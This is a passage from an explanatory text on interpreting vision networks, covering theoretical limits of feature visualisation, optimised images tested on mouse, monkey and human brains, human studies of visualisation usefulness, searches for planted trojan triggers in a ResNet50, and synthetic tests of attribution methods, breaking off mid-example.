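Geirhos and colleagues also asked what someone could learn about a unit from a visualisation if the search worked perfectly. They treat the unit as a function $f$ that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The visualisation provides the image with the highest activation, $x_{\max}$, the image with the lowest, $x_{\min}$, and the two activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Someone then uses any rule they like to predict the activation for every other image from these four facts. The rule's error is the largest gap between a predicted and a true activation.

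Always guessing the value halfway between the two extremes gives an error of at most $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every rule and every unit, there is a unit with the same four facts for which the rule's error is at least that large.

An example with two units shows why. Suppose images differ only in the contrast of their stripes, from 0 (plain grey) to 1 (black and white), and the two units have the following activations, which vary linearly between the listed values.

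| Contrast | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A search that returns plain grey as the minimum and black and white stripes as the maximum is correct for both units. But for stripes with a contrast of 0.5, unit A is inactive and unit B is fully active. If we make the same prediction $p$ for both units, the error is $p$ for unit A and $1 - p$ for unit B, so at least one error is 0.5 or more.

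Repeated searches could distinguish these particular units, because unit B reaches its maximum at every contrast from 0.5 upwards. This difference disappears if unit A instead rises to 0.02 at a contrast of 0.5 and unit B to 0.98. Each unit then has a single maximum and a single minimum, but their activations at 0.5 still differ by 0.96.

The proof covers neural networks in general, including those that have reached the lowest possible expected loss on some set of data. It also covers functions known to only rise or only fall, like the two in the table. For all of these, no method is guaranteed to show even whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. If a unit is known to be convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, the guaranteed error might fall from half of the range to a quarter, but no further.

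A linear unit with a single input can be recovered completely, because two points determine a line, but a linear unit with two pixels as input can't always be. For example, the unit $x_1$ responds to brightness in the first pixel, and the unit $1 - x_2$ responds to darkness in the second. Both have an activation of 1 for the image (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1), but for (1, 1) their activations are 1 and 0. The ambiguity comes from the limits on the pixel values, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could help with such units. For instance, a weak L2 penalty leaves (1, 0) as the best image for the first unit but makes (0, 0) the best image for the second.

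Knowing how quickly the activation can change also helps, if the limit is tight enough. Suppose that changing every pixel by at most δ changes the activation by at most $L\delta$. Then

$$f(x) \ge f_{\max} - L \max_i |x_i - x_{\max,i}|.$$

If the activation ranges from 0 to 1 and $L$ = 2, every image within 0.25 of the maximising image at each pixel has an activation of at least 0.5. With $L$ = 100, this is guaranteed only for images within 0.005, which is little more than the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary image file. A useful guarantee is therefore more likely in networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

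These results concern the worst case, so a rule that was accurate for every photograph but wrong for one image of noise would still count as a failure. People can predict some units' activations from visualisations better than chance. This is compatible with the theory, which rules out only a guarantee that such predictions are correct. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but leave open how often training on real data produces units that compute them.

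They tested one prediction of the theory, that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients. Units with smaller angles in the first steps tended to have better interpretability scores in an earlier human experiment (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path departed from a straight line, was almost uncorrelated with the scores (0.02), so the evidence is only preliminary.

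A maximising image shows that its patterns together are enough to produce a high activation, but not that each pattern is necessary or that a weaker version of a pattern has any effect.

### Treating a visualisation as a hypothesis

One reply to these results is that visualisations were never meant to be the whole explanation, and *Feature Visualization* itself warned that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding on its own. On this view, researchers use the image to form a hypothesis about what a unit responds to, then test it on other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other evidence such as dataset examples.

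One more image, with a contrast of 0.5, is enough to tell the two striped units apart by their activations. For a real unit, the test images should include weak and partial versions of the suggested pattern, as well as images that lack the pattern but resemble the visualisation in other ways. In the captioning network experiment, erasing the bird from a real photograph similarly tested a suspicion based on the optimised images.

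Looking at more dataset examples is not a substitute for such tests. Dataset examples pass the layer-by-layer check automatically because they are natural images, but the theoretical problem applies to them too, because two functions can have the same five or ten highest points and differ everywhere else. Someone can also alter a network so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on natural images stays practically the same, so an outside auditor can't rely on visualisations to show what a network does.

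### Images tested on mouse neurons

A single forward pass confirms that an optimised image activates its unit in an artificial network, but confirming this for a living neuron takes an experiment. Researchers train an artificial network to predict the responses of an animal's neurons, optimise images on that network, and then show the images to the animal.

For *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and colleagues studied five awake mice. On the first day, they recorded more than 2,000 neurons per mouse in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. They showed each mouse 5,000 different greyscale photographs for half a second each, and another 100 photographs ten times each to measure how reliable the responses were. They then trained a small convolutional network to predict the responses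 from the photographs, eye position, pupil size and whether the mouse was running. It reached 77.8% of the maximum accuracy possible given the neurons' variability.

Overnight, the researchers optimised an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse, starting from random noise. They averaged the gradient over four separately trained networks and blurred the image after each step, both of which reduce high-frequency noise. They then adjusted the images to a common average brightness and contrast, and showed them to the same mice over the following days. Without this adjustment, one image could have produced a stronger response than another because it had more contrast.

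The optimised images had sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. This was a surprise because the standard view is that neurons in this area respond best to Gabor patterns, which are patches of parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. Walker and colleagues compared the optimised images with four alternatives. In all five mice, they tested the linear receptive field, which is the image that a purely linear version of the model predicts will be best. In one mouse, they also tested each neuron's best Gabor pattern and its best photograph from a set of 5,000 new ones. They showed that photograph both whole and masked to match the size and position of the optimised image.

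| Alternative | Neurons tested | Optimised image stronger | Significantly stronger | Alternative significantly stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Masked photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Whole photograph | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The advantage of optimised images over photographs is clear for the neurons as a group but much less clear for single neurons. About a third of the neurons responded significantly more to the optimised image than to the masked photograph, and 11 responded significantly more to the photograph. The best photographs closely resembled the optimised images, which suggests that these patterns are common in nature. But on average, only 1.6% of the masked photographs reached more than half of the optimised image's activation, and only 0.04% (two in 5,000) reached more than three quarters.

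Walker and colleagues kept neurons with reliable responses that both the linear and the non-linear model predicted reasonably well. Among these, they chose the 150 per mouse for which the non-linear model had the largest advantage. The results show that Gabor patterns are not the best images for many of these neurons, but because of this selection, they don't show how common such neurons are in the area.

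### Monkeys and human volunteers

In the same year, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) reported a similar experiment on macaque monkeys in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*. They recorded from V4, an area at a later stage of visual processing. They tried to make a chosen recording site fire more than it does for natural images, and to control a group of 5 to 40 sites at once, for instance by making one site highly active while keeping the others quiet.

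*How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* describes a public dataset that matches this experiment. It contains recordings from three monkeys, and its models of the recording sites use AlexNet's internal activations. The monkeys saw each image 31 to 51 times, and the researchers counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared. The naturalistic set consisted of 640 greyscale images of computer-generated objects, such as chairs, faces and planes, on random natural backgrounds.

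Bashivan and colleagues report that their images pushed neural activity beyond naturally occurring levels. They used only 640 images for comparison, so a photograph outside that set might have produced a stronger response than any in it. Their control over whole groups of sites is harder to attribute to the small comparison set. An image with merely high contrast would probably excite many neighbouring sites together, whereas raising activity at one site and not the others requires a model that captures how the sites differ. The researchers describe this control as better than any achieved before, though not yet perfect.

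Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) extended the approach to people in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains many neurons, so the images can only show what a whole population responds to.

Shinkle and Lescroart's model takes activations from 21 layers of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, and reduces them to about 78,000 numbers per image. A linear regression finds the weights that best predict each voxel's response to two hours of film clips. These weights define a direction in the network's activation space, which the search can maximise like any other. For a brain region, they averaged the weights of its voxels and subtracted the average weights of all five regions studied. The image therefore emphasises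 what distinguishes that region from the other four.

The images for a face-selective region contained parts of faces, and those for a scene-selective region looked like scenes. In a first test, the researchers showed the images to two volunteers in a scanner. In each volunteer, four of the five regions responded more strongly to images made for that region than to images made for other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one volunteer but in only one region for the other. In a second test, the researchers made images from the average predictions for four people and showed these images to four others. Three regions, including those selective for faces and bodies, responded significantly more strongly to the matching images.

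This shows that the images affected the intended regions selectively, and that the effect carries over to new people. Shinkle and Lescroart did not compare the images with photographs, so they may excite the face region less than an ordinary portrait does. They also made images for single voxels outside the known regions and found a patch whose images resembled upright bodies. They treat this as a suggestion that still needs to be tested experimentally, because they showed volunteers only the images for whole regions.

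### What a match with the brain leaves open

These experiments are a demanding test of the model. It learned from photographs or film, but the search looked for images with extreme predicted responses, where a flaw in the model is most likely to affect the result. A pattern that excited only the model, as an adversarial example might, would have failed the test when shown to the animals. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* takes a match between predicted and measured responses as proof that the network can capture how pixels lead to neural responses. The match supports this for the kinds of image the animals saw, but a network can predict a response without computing it as the brain does. Metamers also show that networks and people discard different information.

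We learn less about the neuron from the experiments. A strong response confirms that the image excites it, but an image that excites it more may exist in a part of image space where the model is wrong. The neuron's own firing can guide the search instead. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, monkeys view a batch of generated images for a tenth of a second each, and an algorithm uses the measured firing rates to choose the next batch. This method needs no model of the neuron, but it can find only images that the generator can produce, so two searches run side by side, each with a different generator.

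Even the image that excites a neuron most doesn't describe how the neuron responds to other images, and it isn't necessarily the best summary of what the neuron does. Walker and colleagues used each optimised image as a linear filter, multiplying it pixel by pixel with another image and adding the products to predict the neuron's response. Linear receptive fields made better predictions when used in the same way, even though they excited most neurons less than the optimised images did.

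Many different images may also excite a neuron about equally. Walker and colleagues' searches reached much the same image from different starting points, so the researchers inferred that their selected neurons had few obvious invariances, meaning changes to an image that leave the response the same. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers later used the same closed loop to look for invariances directly, in the same layers of the mouse visual cortex. They found that neurons differ in how invariant they are, and that neurons receiving a connection tend to be more invariant than the neurons that send it. Separate searches can easily miss such differences when they aren't rewarded for producing varied images.

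A neuron may also respond to a change differently depending on the rest of the image. For example, if a unit's activation is $|x_1 - x_2|$, making the first pixel slightly brighter raises the activation when that pixel is the brighter of the two and lowers it when it is the darker. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* reports a comparable effect in living cells. The small change that would most increase a cell's response varied systematically with the photograph shown, and the paper concludes that no single most exciting image can summarise such a cell.

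A neuron's weakest responses can be informative too. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons in macaque V1 and V4 that respond to most images to some degree. The researchers optimised images for these neurons' lowest and highest predicted responses, and used the model to search more than a million naturalistic images for both extremes. A low response can reveal that a pattern suppresses the neuron, which the most exciting image can't show. But even both extremes together don't determine the responses in between, as units A and B illustrate.

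## Tests with people and with planted faults

A unit's most and least activating images can't guarantee correct predictions about its response to images in between, but people might still predict its behaviour well enough in practice. To test this, researchers have asked volunteers to look at visualisations and predict how a unit will respond to new photographs. They have also trained faults into networks and checked whether visualisations help people recognise what triggers each fault.

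High accuracy alone is weak evidence that an explanation helps, because people may do well without it. A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), therefore defines the utility of an explanation as how often people predict correctly with it minus how often they do so without it. It defines debugging utility in the same way, using the probability that people fix an error. If people predict with 68% accuracy when they have an explanation, the gain is 18 percentage points if they would otherwise be right half the time, but only 8 points if they would otherwise be right 60% of the time.

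### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels inside Inception-V1. Each participant saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Guessing would be right half the time. To help them, one side of the screen showed up to nine other images that strongly activated the channel, and in some conditions the other side showed images with very low activations. These reference images were either visualisations made with the method from *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet.

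In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with visualisations, 92% with photographs and close to 50% without reference images. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline, and the result surprised them.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number and kind of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for a photograph and 64% for a visualisation. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 91% for photographs and 72% for visualisations. The 91% is almost the same as in the first experiment, but the 72% is ten points lower, so it is less certain how much better photographs are than that they are better. Accuracy did not differ significantly with participants' experience of neural networks, or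 when random channels were replaced with ones that researchers had picked because their visualisations were easy to interpret.

The test images are photographs, which might seem to give reference photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues answer that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. But the task can also reward a superficial match. If a unit responds to branches and all its reference photographs show birds on branches, a participant who thinks it responds to birds will still pick the right photograph.

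### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that penalises this mistake. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each with a uniform colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. If one square covers the bird and the other the branch, people need to know which the unit responds to. Visualisations should have an advantage here if, as *Feature Visualization* argues, optimisation separates causes from correlates.

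The study had 323 online participants, and the main experiment used 50 for each kind of reference image. Accuracy was about 68% with visualisations. It was 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and visualisations, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Without any reference images it was 60%. Only the difference between having reference images and having none was significant.

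People could beat chance without visualisations because some squares covered the main object and others covered empty sky. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave an accuracy of 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area. With visualisations, people scored about eight percentage points higher than without them and about five points higher than either rule. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain these small gains, since the two lead researchers did the task and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants.

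The test is coarse, however. In a 224 × 224 image, the square covers 16% of the area, so it will often hide a dog's eye together with most of its face. A visualisation showing that the unit responds only to the eye would give participants no advantage. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the human study of MACO closely followed this design. That study had no group that saw photographs, so MACO's good results don't show that it would do better than photographs.

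### More networks and less extreme photographs

Most of this evidence came from one network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 online participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Accuracy with reference photographs was around 80% for every network and did not improve with network size or the amount of training data.

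Photographs helped people more than visualisations did in every network tested with both. The researchers left out visualisations for vision transformers because the standard method didn't produce coherent images. Visualisations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary version, but still much less than photographs did.

The settings could have contributed to the gap. Those tuned for GoogLeNet worked badly on other networks, so the researchers searched for the strongest diversity term at which a unit's visualisations still activated it at least as much as any photograph in the dataset. This rule treated all networks alike, but a weaker diversity term might have produced clearer images with fewer unrelated details.

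For two of the networks, the researchers also made the task harder. They replaced the most and least activating test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, for example from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and kept the same reference images. In a collection of 1.28 million photographs, nearly 13,000 activate the unit more than one at the 99th percentile does. Accuracy fell almost to chance with visualisations and also fell sharply with reference photographs. The units that people predicted well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted well in the harder version.

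This is close to what the example of the two striped units would suggest. People learned something about the most extreme photographs, but it hardly helped them with the next most extreme ones. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so there was no sign that the most extreme photographs reflected a separate kind of behaviour.

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) introduced an automatic interpretability score for single units and reported that it correlates well with the human results.

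### Right answers without understanding the feature

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that participants in the two-photograph task can succeed by elimination. If one photograph resembles the weakly activating references, the other must be the right answer. To measure this, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

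The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order. Elimination could also explain some of the advantage of photographs over visualisations, since a photograph is easier to compare with another photograph than with a visualisation. It can't explain all of it, because photographs also did better when Borowski and colleagues showed only strongly activating images.

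Instead of this task, Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new photograph where they expected a sparse feature to be active, or to describe the feature in their own words. They tested six vision transformers and analysed responses from 377 participants. They scored each click using a heatmap made by an attribution method, with 50% for a pixel of average heat and 100% for the hottest pixel. Median scores ranged from 71% for the vision model DINOv2 to 86% for a transformer trained on labelled photographs.

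The researchers treat 50% as chance, but random clicking would often score less. If 80% of the pixels are cooler than average, a random click scores 35% on average. The heatmap only estimates where the feature is active, though the models ranked in broadly the same order when a second attribution method provided the scores.

Participants saw a MACO visualisation, nine photographs and their heatmaps together, so we can't tell how much the visualisation helped. But the study shows that people can feel sure of a wrong interpretation. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement between descriptions. The clarity ratings that favoured EnergyDPS therefore can't replace a test of prediction.

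### Twelve faults with known triggers

All these experiments concern how units respond to ordinary photographs, which favours dataset examples. A network may also respond to something that no available photograph contains, and dataset examples can't reveal that response. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether optimised images can. They trained twelve faults, known as trojans, into a ResNet50 network, each of which makes it assign a wrong class when a particular trigger is present.

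| Type of fault | Trigger | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (4 faults) | A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style (4 faults) | The whole image redrawn in another style | The style of a jaguar picture makes any image a "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
| Natural feature (4 faults) | An object that happens to be in a photograph | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

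To plant the faults, the researchers altered a small share of ImageNet's training images and trained the network on the whole set for two more rounds. They pasted in the trigger and changed the label for patch faults, but changed only the label for natural features. Half of the patch and style faults work only in images of one class. For example, a strawberry makes the network label a red wolf "goose" but has no such effect on other animals. After the extra training, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.9 percentage points lower.

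Casper and colleagues first tried 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch trigger. They measured how closely each method's map matched the patch's location, and compared the result with that of an edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector in both networks tested.

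The measure may be unfair to some methods. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes alone, a map that highlights only the eyes is right but matches the whole patch poorly. Generated null features avoid this problem, because no part of them should receive any credit.

### Nine ways of searching for a trigger

The attribution methods received images that already contained the trigger. The synthesis methods had to construct it from the network and the name of the wrong class, using ordinary photographs only as backgrounds or as a source of candidates. The researchers tested seven existing methods and two of their own.

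Four of the existing methods are forms of feature visualisation. They maximise either the logit of the wrong class or the ten neurons in the last hidden layer that raise this logit most. For each target, one version optimises the image's Fourier components and the other uses a convolutional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that generates the image.

The other methods look for something that changes the network's answer when added to an existing photograph. The simplest case is an adversarial patch. At each step, the search pastes the patch at a random place in a random photograph and uses the gradient of the wrong class's score to adjust the patch's pixels. TABOR, a method for detecting planted faults, also penalises the size of the trigger.

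Robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) make the patch with an image generator. The existing version optimises activations inside the generator and produces one patch at a time. One of the two new methods, RFLA-Gen, trains the generator's weights instead, so it can produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, makes patches with the existing version of RFLA, then searches about 265,000 real images for those that produce similar activations in the network under study. It pastes the 300 closest matches into photographs and keeps the ten that raise the probability of the wrong class the most.

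Any of these searches can miss the trigger and find ordinary evidence for the class instead. A picture of a bullfrog also raises the "bullfrog" score, whether it fills the image or only a patch.

### Which triggers people recognised

For each fault, participants saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, some similar in colour or meaning to the right answer. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each of the nine methods and 100 who saw the images from all nine.

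| Method | What the search changes | Average result with participants |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | A trigger, with penalties on its size | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier (class logit) | Frequency components of a whole image | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier (inner neurons) | Frequency components of a whole image | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN (inner neurons) | A network that generates a whole image | In between |
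| Feature visualisation, CPPN (class logit) | A network that generates a whole image | Among the best |
| Adversarial patch | The pixels of a patch | In between |
| RFLA, existing version | Activations inside an image generator | Among the best |
| RFLA-Gen | The weights of an image generator | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | The choice of real images to paste | Among the best |

Even the best methods had average success rates below 50%. Showing people the images from all nine methods gave the highest average, but not by a significant margin. No method was generally successful on the style faults.

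The two visualisations of the class logit differ only in how they represent the image, yet one was among the best methods and the other among the worst. This is the study's clearest sign that the constraint on the image can matter as much as the choice of unit. Visualising inner neurons was less useful than visualising the class logit. The researchers suggest that the network recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and that many inner neurons respond to unrelated things.

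The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers can make a useless image look informative. TABOR's images were essentially noise, but for some style faults the noise may have resembled the right option more than the others. The real chance level may therefore differ from 12.5%, as it did from 50% in the two-photograph task. The researchers could have measured it by showing a separate group of people images made from a network without the faults.

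### The 2024 competition

A competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, invited other researchers to do better on the same network. The first challenge was to help online participants identify the twelve known triggers more often than the previous record of 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) features four entries, of which the one by Yun and colleagues set a new record.

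RFLA-Gen2 modifies RFLA-Gen. It penalises patches that resemble the target class, so it is less likely to generate a bullfrog when the target class is bullfrog but the trigger is a smiley. It also compares the faulty network's predictions with those of a network without the planted faults.

In the second challenge, contestants had to guess the secret triggers of four more natural-feature faults. They knew the wrong classes and could use any method. The triggers were a spoon (which produced "lawn mower"), a carrot ("drum"), a chair ("coho salmon") and a potted plant ("punching bag").

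| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues, FEUD | Spoon | Basket (wrong) | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree (wrong) |
| Hieu Minh Nguyen, SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel (wrong) | White dog (wrong) | Boxing gloves (wrong) |

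TextCAVs found all four without generating any images. It uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction in the network's activation space, then measures how much the score of the wrong class changes along that direction. It does this for a long list of words in both the faulty network and an ordinary ImageNet network, and ranks the words by the difference. "Wing" might raise the "cicada" score in both networks, but "fork" should do so only in the faulty one.

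Prototype Generation is the method closest to ordinary feature visualisation. It optimises pixels directly to activate a class logit, with weak constraints and a diversity term. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the logit tended to produce stronger, natural features of the class, which obscured the trigger. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but the tendency remained.

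FEUD optimises a patch, uses CLIP to describe it in words, and then uses a diffusion model to redraw it from the patch and the description. Casper and colleagues considered FEUD's pictures the most realistic in the competition. The diffusion model will also produce a realistic picture from a wrong description, so a realistic picture of a basket is no evidence that baskets trigger the fault.

The two entries that found every secret trigger both compared the faulty network with a clean one. Someone who suspects that an outsider has tampered with a standard network may have a clean copy. But if a network learned a fault from its original training data, no clean copy exists, and another network trained on the same data may well have the same fault.

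Across both studies, at least one method succeeded on each patch and natural-feature fault, but the style faults remained unsolved. The perfect scores on the secret faults don't measure performance on style faults, because none of the secret faults were styles.

### From planted faults to ordinary ones

A known trigger allows an objective score, but planted faults may be easier to find than ordinary ones. Casper and colleagues point out that the network learns planted faults strongly, and they chose triggers that the public would easily recognise. For each natural feature, they relabelled about one training image in 1,500, which in a set of 1.28 million adds roughly 850 photographs to a class of about 1,300. A fault caused by a few mislabelled images would probably affect the network much less.

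The searches also began with the name of the wrong class, and the survey participants chose from a list that contained the trigger. Someone inspecting an ordinary network does not know whether it has a fault or which of its 1,000 classes a fault would affect. They would have to decide which of many strange-looking visualisations to investigate, and neither study measured how often people would see a fault where there is none.

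In other ways, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. A smiley has nothing to do with bullfrogs, so the search has to find it among all the normal features of the class. The arm in the dumbbell images was part of what the network had learned about dumbbells, and plain optimisation revealed it without anyone looking for a fault. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much failing their benchmark should count against a tool.

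SNAFUE also revealed faults in a ResNet-18 where none had been planted. Pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope can make the network answer "carton", and adding a young child to a tandem bicycle can make it answer "tricycle". Across 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, 6.9% of the selected patches produced the wrong class in at least half of the test images, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the wrong class itself. For pairs of unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 produced the wrong class that often.

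These faults are real in the sense that pasting in the patch reliably changes the network's answer. But nobody had a list of the network's faults beforehand, so the experiment can't show how many SNAFUE missed. In a separate test on the patch faults, the researchers included the true triggers among the real images SNAFUE could choose from, and it selected the right one in only two of four cases.

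Both studies measured whether people could identify a trigger, but not whether they could then repair the network. Identifying a trigger is only the first part of debugging utility as *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines it.

The survey also had no group that saw dataset examples. Ordinary photographs would have been useless for finding the patch faults because none contains the trigger. For the natural features, though, the photographs with the highest "cicada" scores might have included some with forks, and people might have noticed the forks as easily as they did in the optimised images.

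## Building inputs with known contributions to test attribution methods

To test an attribution method, researchers have to know what the network used. Outlines that people draw around objects can't establish this. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which its method highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as the butterfly. Judged by an outline of the butterfly, highlighting the leaf is a mistake, but the network may well have used the leaf as evidence.

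Another test changes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the class score falls. But the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score could fall for that reason alone.

### Controlling the data, the network or the input

Researchers have more control if they generate the images themselves. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds don't help predict the class, so a method that highlights them is probably mistaken.

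A network trained to identify squares may use only their corners. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label. A network trained on these images reached 100% accuracy on them using only the objects at the edge. An attribution map that correctly left out the central objects would be marked wrong if it were compared with all the objects relevant to the label. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes more generally between the features responsible for a label and the features that influence a model's prediction.

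Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of several fixed colours and uses the counts as class scores, so every pixel of those colours matters equally. *XAI-Units* (2025) also pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a test called DiFull, which arranges several images in a grid and cuts the connections between each class score and the images of other classes, so those images can't affect the score. The drawback of these tests is that they use a network built or modified for the purpose.

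Khakzar and colleagues keep a trained network fixed and control its input. They start with a reference input $X$, an image of random noise that represents the absence of any feature. A feature $f$ is a patch of pixels with particular values, and $X_{\{f\}}$ is the noise image with that patch pasted in. To remove the feature, they restore the original noise.

Let $\Phi_t$ be the network's output for class $t$. To generate a feature for this class, the search minimises a loss $L^t_f$ by changing only the pixels in the patch. The loss is either $-\Phi_t(X_{\{f\}})$, which makes the output as high as possible, or a cross-entropy that brings the output close to a chosen constant $c$.

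### Dividing an output among features

The effect of removing a feature can depend on which other features are present. The Shapley value takes every combination into account. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a cost or a gain among players. For attribution, the players are the features, and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, the value of feature $i$ is

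$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the change in the output when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. The same result comes from adding the features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the output, and averaging over all possible orders.

This still leaves open what "absent" means. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that different choices lead to very different attributions. In the version they call Baseline Shapley, an absent feature takes its value from a baseline, just as noise replaces a removed patch in Khakzar and colleagues' images. With two patches there are only two orders, and four images are enough:

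$$s_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big].$$

If every pixel of a 100 × 100 image were a player, there would be 10,000! orders, so methods for real images have to approximate.

Researchers justify the Shapley value and its rivals by axioms, which are properties that any good attribution should have.

| Axiom | If | The attribution must be |
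|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs | Not zero for that feature |
| Dummy | The output doesn't depend on the feature at any values of the features | Zero |
| Null player | Removing the feature never changes the output, whichever other features are present | Zero |
| Completeness | (always) | In total, the output minus the baseline's output |
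| Symmetry | Swapping two features never changes the output, and their values match in both the input and the baseline | Equal for both |

Baseline Shapley satisfies all five. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proposes a cheaper method, integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

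Integrated gradients satisfies every axiom in the table except the null-player axiom.

A proof about an ideal method may not cover the version people run. Deep SHAP, for example, applies the Shapley value one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the function $x_1x_2x_3$ with every input at 1 and a baseline of zeros. Symmetry requires each input to receive a third of the attribution. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first and then by $x_3$, Deep SHAP gives $x_3$ a half and the other two a quarter each. Because of such gaps between proof and practice, Khakzar and colleagues want to check the axioms by experiment as well as by proof.

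### Two functions small enough to check by hand

Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), and take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2(1 - x_2).$$

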